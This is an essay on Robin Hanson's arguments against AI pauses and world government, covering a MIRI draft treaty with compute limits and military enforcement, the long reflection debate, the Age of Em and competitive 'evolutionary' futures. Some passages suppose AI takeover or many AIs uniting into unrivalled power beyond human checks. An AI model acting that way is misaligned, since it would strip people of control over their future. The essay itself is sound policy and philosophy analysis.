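A reader asked who would provide the insurance and who could afford to pay out. This is a serious problem, because if AI took most jobs, almost every policyholder would claim at once. An insurer might cope by holding shares in AI companies, which should rise in value as wages fall, but Hanson does not go into such details in his post.

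### A draft treaty

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has described in detail what a global halt might look like. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping everyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people can do it safely, which they think could take decades. They argue that partial pauses would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

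Their draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The draft's upper limit is strict enough to prohibit training runs that developers had already carried out by 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations.

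The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable or reduces the computation needed to train it. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train now would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission unless the limits were also lowered. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor them, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

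Countries would verify compliance through inspections, satellite images, other intelligence and reports from whistleblowers, who could claim asylum. Officials would interview AI researchers and track where former researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff in total.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member state could sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, even in a country that had never signed. The draft rules out annexation and regime change, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

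### How close the treaty comes to world government

The United States and China would give up little power under this draft. They would be the first members of an executive council that acts only by consensus, so neither could impose a decision on the other. Either could veto a special inspection of a suspected site on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and, in the end, its own forces, much as nuclear rivals do now. The treaty's technical staff would have no army. Nations would go on competing as before outside advanced AI, and Hanson mainly wants to protect that competition.

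Other countries would have much less say. They could propose amendments, but the council could ignore these and pass its own without asking them. A country that stayed out could face sanctions or an air strike. Two powers acting together could therefore impose their will on everyone else, which amounts to a world government for this one subject. The council's authority could also grow, since the draft allows it to extend the research ban to new approaches to AI.

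Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, made a harsher charge on a panel at the DealBook Summit in November 2026, saying that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). He was disagreeing with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models and use the time to make them more secure. That partly answers Hanson's point about learning, because people would keep gaining experience with existing models, though not with stronger ones.

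Hodak's charge exaggerates how much control a pause would need at first. Few people own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so most of the monitoring would fall on data centres and a few thousand specialists. Bostrom's camera tags would be far more intrusive. But the charge would become more accurate if AI methods kept improving despite the research ban, because inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines.

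It would also be more accurate if the pause came late. Scher and colleagues warn that limits on training are enough only if they take effect before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. After that, authorities would have to control how people use existing models, which is more invasive. Hodak told the same panel that today's models already count as artificial general intelligence. If he is right, limits on training may no longer be enough. Someone who shares Hanson's fear of central power but expects a pause eventually therefore has a reason to want it early.

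Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their scheme, but they think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeys it, leaving one to ten people with unrivalled power. Hanson would reject this comparison because he expects many firms to advance together. People will therefore tolerate more central power to control AI the more they expect AI to centralize power anyway.

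*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, inspired the proposal. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book argues far less fully for the treaty, and for adopting it now, than for the danger. Scher and colleagues supply part of the missing argument, but they concede that the political will does not exist. The US government's current plans are much smaller. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October 2026 that the government would propose a warning system for AI incidents to China, according to Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026).

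### Whether a pause would become permanent

Hanson's rule that committees never let go has exceptions. Drug regulators hold back new medicines until they are satisfied with the trials, and then approve many. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 survey of the pause debate, mentions a similar regulator as an option for AI models too small to be banned. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to prohibit certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA and allow other work under guidelines. They also mention that the United States used arms-export rules to restrict private work on cryptography until 1996.

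Hanson could fairly reply that a single drug is a small change, and that American software companies fought the cryptography rules partly because they feared losing business to foreign rivals. A global ban on AI would remove that fear because it would apply to foreign rivals too.

The draft treaty has no fixed end date. Conditions for lifting it might include a research field with years of success at making AI safe, broad agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and to the concentration of power. But every council member would have to consent to relaxing the rules. Scher and colleagues value this requirement as protection against short-term pressure. It would also make the council very similar to the committee Hanson describes, with the added problem that the United States or China could keep the ban going for reasons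 unrelated to safety, for instance because it expected the other to win the AI race once the ban ended.

The treaty might just as well collapse. Scher and colleagues list secret state projects and countries outside the agreement as threats to it, and they foresee leaders wondering whether to abandon it and build superintelligence before a hidden rival does. One of Hanson's readers thought AI research was too widespread and valuable for any pause to work. If so, a pause could end too soon to do civilization much lasting harm. Hanson's fear applies to a pause that works for generations, which would require far more power over research and private computers than the draft treaty initially provides.

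In June 2026, the US government banned Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira called the government's reasons boneheaded but welcomed the ban as proof that a government can pause AI. But Anthropic released a later version of Fable for general use that November.

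## Would a controlled, stagnant world be worse than an uncontrolled one?

Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a pause that would last many generations and cover much more than AI. Humanity would put off irreversible steps, such as settling other stars, until it had worked out what is worth doing. Hanson attacked the idea in October 2021, and in the argument that followed he came close to saying whether a stagnant world would be worse than an uncontrolled one.

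### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord described the plan in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future. Humanity would first reach "existential security", a condition in which the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then reflect, and finally act on its conclusions.

Supporters differ widely on how long this should take. In the passages Hanson quotes, Ord suggests centuries or more, Wei Dai thousands or millions of years, and the philosopher William MacAskill perhaps a million. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford that suggests tens of thousands of years, a figure MacAskill has also used. In a description quoted in *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people with far better technology than ours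 debating what is of value, without making any real move to expand into space.

The case for such patience depends on how long civilization could last. If it could last a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would take up only 1/100,000 of that time, and choosing a slightly better future might be worth far more than the time lost. On a sympathetic reading, the figures describe how long it would be worth waiting, not how long anyone expects moral philosophy to take.

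Ord guesses that security needs only "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He does not ask for a world government with a single point of control, which he warns could bring global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. MacAskill has since turned to a looser idea, "viatopia", a state of the world from which humanity could steer towards an excellent future without yet knowing what that future would look like.

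### Hanson's attack

Hanson begins by arguing that people's small choices tend to move together, because people share expectations and desires and react to one another. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. No one decided that whole cities should depend on cars, for example, but undoing that dependence would now mean rebuilding those cities.

Stopping such change for centuries would therefore take far more than Ord's bare minimum. To prevent all practically irreversible change, an authority would have to watch how everyone lives, not just the few governments and their weapons that it would watch to prevent nuclear war. Hanson thinks this broader coordination "really would deserve the name 'world government'".

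People living through the pause would also grow used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it proper or even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could block that, and the pause might last forever. Hanson quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asked why people who had managed 10,000 years of shared philosophy would ever want to stop. Stocker also doubted that anyone could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum".

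The order of Ord's phases also raises a difficulty. Bringing existential risk close to zero may itself require irreversible decisions about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds. The reference entry *Long reflection* points out that humanity is supposed to leave these decisions for the reflection.

The strength of this attack depends on what the pause would forbid. One commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post argued that a long reflection could permit many changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible in principle. Hanson answered that, given enough money and coordination, perhaps nothing except total extinction is irreversible. He has a point, because a rule that narrow would forbid almost nothing. But Ord is mainly concerned with bold actions that could lock in much of the future, and some of those involve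 few people. For example, a ban on launching starships would be hard to maintain forever, but it would barely affect daily life.

Ord's list also includes genetic improvements to human biology, which billions of parents might want for their children. Another forum commenter imagined governments funding Alzheimer's research while imposing a thousand-year ban on living past 120. Hanson's claim about intrusive control is convincing for technologies like these.

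A commenter raised a different objection to Hanson's prediction that people would come to love a static world. The commenter argued that people seem well adapted to stasis, since most of human history was static compared with the last two centuries, and that this is a reason not to expect a pause to transform society. This adaptation also makes a permanent pause more likely, because people who are comfortable in a static world have little reason to leave it.

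The veto is easier to fix. If the pause ended on a set date unless a strong consensus extended it, a small group could end it but could not prolong it. That would not help if nearly everyone had come to prefer the pause.

Hanson concedes that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to think about especially important decisions. A temporary AI pause would be such a case. One commenter asked whether a moratorium of several decades on the most powerful AI would count as a long reflection, and expected progress against poverty and disease to continue during it. Such a world would be controlled in one respect but not stagnant. Hanson's objection applies to it only if the controls spread or never end. Another commenter noted that humanity will probably have built human-level AI, or failed to, within a century or two. A reflection lasting many centuries would then start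 too late to decide the outcome.

### The Age of Em as the alternative

One critic on the forum agreed that the long reflection sounded rather dystopian but thought the alternatives were worse, including destruction by AI and the future Hanson describes in his book. Another said the dispute was really about values, because Hanson does not want a future that is good by anything like present human standards.

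In *The Age of Em*, emulated brains, or ems, do nearly all the work. Because copying a worker is cheap, wages fall close to the cost of keeping one running. Employers favour minds happy to work nearly all the time. Crime is low and everyone has a job. The critic quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who pointed out that *Brave New World* offers the same comforts. Alexander granted that our ancestors would be just as horrified by us, but thought people may defend their own values even if they are provincial and arbitrary.

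Hanson rejected the critic's description of him, replying, "I have values." He said the Age of Em contains much of what he values, probably more than today's world does.

Hanson had defended the book against his colleague Bryan Caplan in an exchange on Econlib (2016). He wrote in the book that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago and still are for a billion people. Caplan replied that parents who learned their child would live on such a wage would only feel worse on hearing this. Hanson said he had offered the fact to change how readers think about low wages, and that it was not his job to make them like the future he described. In another Econlib (2016) post that month, Caplan wrote that even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate the disaster he had in mind. A reader disagreed, assuming ems have experiences, and compared giving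 up the body to replacing limbs with better artificial ones.

The reader's proviso is partly a factual question that nobody yet knows how to answer. Caplan's judgement does not depend on the answer. If no number of contented ems can make up for what biological humans lose, showing that ems are conscious and happy will not change his mind.

### A ranking he never quite accepted

On the forum, a commenter suggested that anyone who expects the Age of Em and opposes a long reflection must prefer the first to the second. Hanson replied that he sees "an unconstrained Age of Em as better than an eternal long reflection". He did not compare it with a reflection that ends. A commenter then proposed a full ranking of his preferences, from worst to best:

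1. extinction
2. an eternal long reflection
3. an unconstrained Age of Em
4. a century of reflection, followed by an Age of Em under constraints
5. an Age of Em under constraints, with no reflection first

Hanson neither accepted nor rejected the list. He said he was not very confident that constraints chosen after a long reflection would improve the Age of Em or the ages after it. When the commenter asked whether he would agree with the order if the reflection did reduce bad outcomes, Hanson answered only that it would also have to increase good ones. His doubts were about the top of the list, and he did not object to placing extinction at the bottom.

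If Hanson considers extinction worse than eternal stagnation, his case against control depends on how likely each outcome is, as well as how bad it is. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a good future has a value of 1, and eternal stagnation has a value r between them. Suppose also that an uncontrolled world has a chance p of ending in extinction, and that control would remove this risk but has a chance q of never ending. The expected value is then 1 − p for the uncontrolled world and 1 − q(1 − r) for the controlled one, so the uncontrolled world is better only if p is smaller than q(1 − r).

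If eternal stagnation is worth half as much as a good future, the results are as follows.

| Chance of extinction without control | Control is the better choice if its chance of never ending is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% |

Hanson puts the chance of a sudden AI takeover well below 1%, so even a small chance of permanent stagnation is enough for him to reject control. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could share all his values and still choose control, even with a one-in-three chance that control would be permanent.

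The calculation favours control because it assumes that control removes all risk of extinction, although Hanson thinks a world government might destroy civilization. It also treats every uncontrolled future without extinction as good, which Caplan would deny. The proposed ranking does not define extinction. Hanson regards AIs as descendants, so he might not rank a world in which they had replaced humans last.

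### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition can take the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Guive Assadi calls this an evolutionary future in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023). Under his definition, such a future may or may not be bad.

Farming is Assadi's main historical example. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but no group could have stopped the change by refusing to farm.

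Hanson could use the same example. A global authority of hunter-gatherers might well have voted against farming, and then nobody would have had the wealth and medicine that eventually followed. But industrial growth began almost ten thousand years after farming did, so the early farmers themselves got very little in return.

Assadi fears that digital minds could undergo a similar process much faster. They could copy and modify themselves, and those that worked best would multiply. They might come to enjoy their work more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they would stop being conscious because consciousness did not help them compete. A later generation might stop the competition and choose its future freely, but with values that the competition had already changed.

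He identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack, which would let each group ignore its rivals. If such a future is inevitable without all three, its probability is at least the product of three numbers:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

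If each step has a 50% probability, the chance is at least 12.5%. Bringing this minimum below 1% would require about 80% confidence in each safeguard in turn. These figures assume that humanity does not die out or lose control to AI first.

Assadi cites Caplan on global tyranny and Hanson on rot, and thinks coordination among states may be more promising than a single world government. He also suggests that a decision to prevent an evolutionary future may achieve little if competition shapes history more than decisions do.

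Hanson's book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes a future harsher than the Age of Em. A million years from now, colonists are spreading across the galaxy, technology has stopped improving, and no central power can reach the frontier. Each colony uses up its star's resources as fast as it can and sends out seeds for new colonies, of which only one succeeds on average. Any colony that spends much on comfort falls behind, so those at the front are all descended from colonies that spent almost nothing on it. If every colony devoted itself wholly to the race, the front would leave wreckage and abandoned settlements behind it.

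Hanson thinks these colonists could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in lives as hard as those of wild animals. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants. He neither praises nor condemns the result, and says his attitude must depend on "the other realistic options on the table". In the same chapter, he accepts that a strong and stable central government could prevent the race by holding every colonist to one standard personality. The government would have to act early, because colonists would soon be too far away to control.

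Carl Shulman argued in September 2012, on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, that competitors in such a race need not give up much. He imagines two civilizations that start spreading through space at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expansion, and the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed and wait to create happy lives until there is little left to claim. Their probes need only carry an extra instruction to do so, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

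Because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years. The race would end before that handicap mattered, though it would eventually be decisive over an unlimited distance. Error-correcting codes could protect the instruction from the copying errors that drive evolution in animals. An even split with the Locusts would then give the Eudaimonians about half of what they could have achieved alone.

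The first commenter on the blog seems to have been Hanson, since Shulman answered "Thanks Robin". He agreed, provided the patient colonists controlled a large share of the original frontier, and warned that waiting would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Another commenter pointed out that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Hanson's chapter already allows for something similar, because colonies that hold back a tiny share of their resources could fill the regions behind the front with life.

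Shulman's argument weakens the case for a world government in space, because a civilization can protect its values there without controlling its rivals. It is a weaker answer to Assadi's fear about digital minds on Earth, because the Eudaimonians enter the race with their values already settled and safely copied. Competition could change a society's values long before it launches a probe. To follow Shulman's strategy, a society would first have to decide what it values, which is what Ord wanted the long reflection for.

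### Bad goals in governments and in AIs

Hanson separated the risks common to all descendants from those specific to AI in response to a charge of inconsistency. A reader of *Beware Competent World Govt* had argued on Overcoming Bias that superintelligent AIs would probably govern themselves very effectively, so bad goals in them would be as dangerous as bad goals in a competent world government. The reader saw one way to resolve the inconsistency, which was to explain why AIs would be less prone than people to harmful cultural drift.

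Hanson did not offer such an explanation, but his distinction removes the contradiction. He can believe that any powerful successor with bad goals is dangerous without believing that AI is unusually dangerous. The distinction also gives him a reason not to stop AI. If every kind of descendant brings the same danger, stopping AI only changes which descendants bring it.

But a danger that all descendants share may still be very large, and when it arrives matters. Without AI, powerful descendants with strange values would probably appear later, giving people longer to prepare. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know the total risk AI would bring forward, including risk that other descendants would eventually have posed.

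Hanson could have given a better answer by drawing on his views about competition. The government he fears is dangerous because it has no rivals, whereas he expects many AIs to keep one another in check. The AI equivalent of that government would be a single AI that dominated the world, which he thinks very unlikely. This defence works only while the AIs remain divided. If better government lets organizations grow as large as Hanson predicts, AIs that governed themselves as well as the reader expects could unite without any one of them first pulling ahead of the rest. Competition among AIs could then produce the unrivalled power that Hanson warns about, even if no government had tried to control AI.
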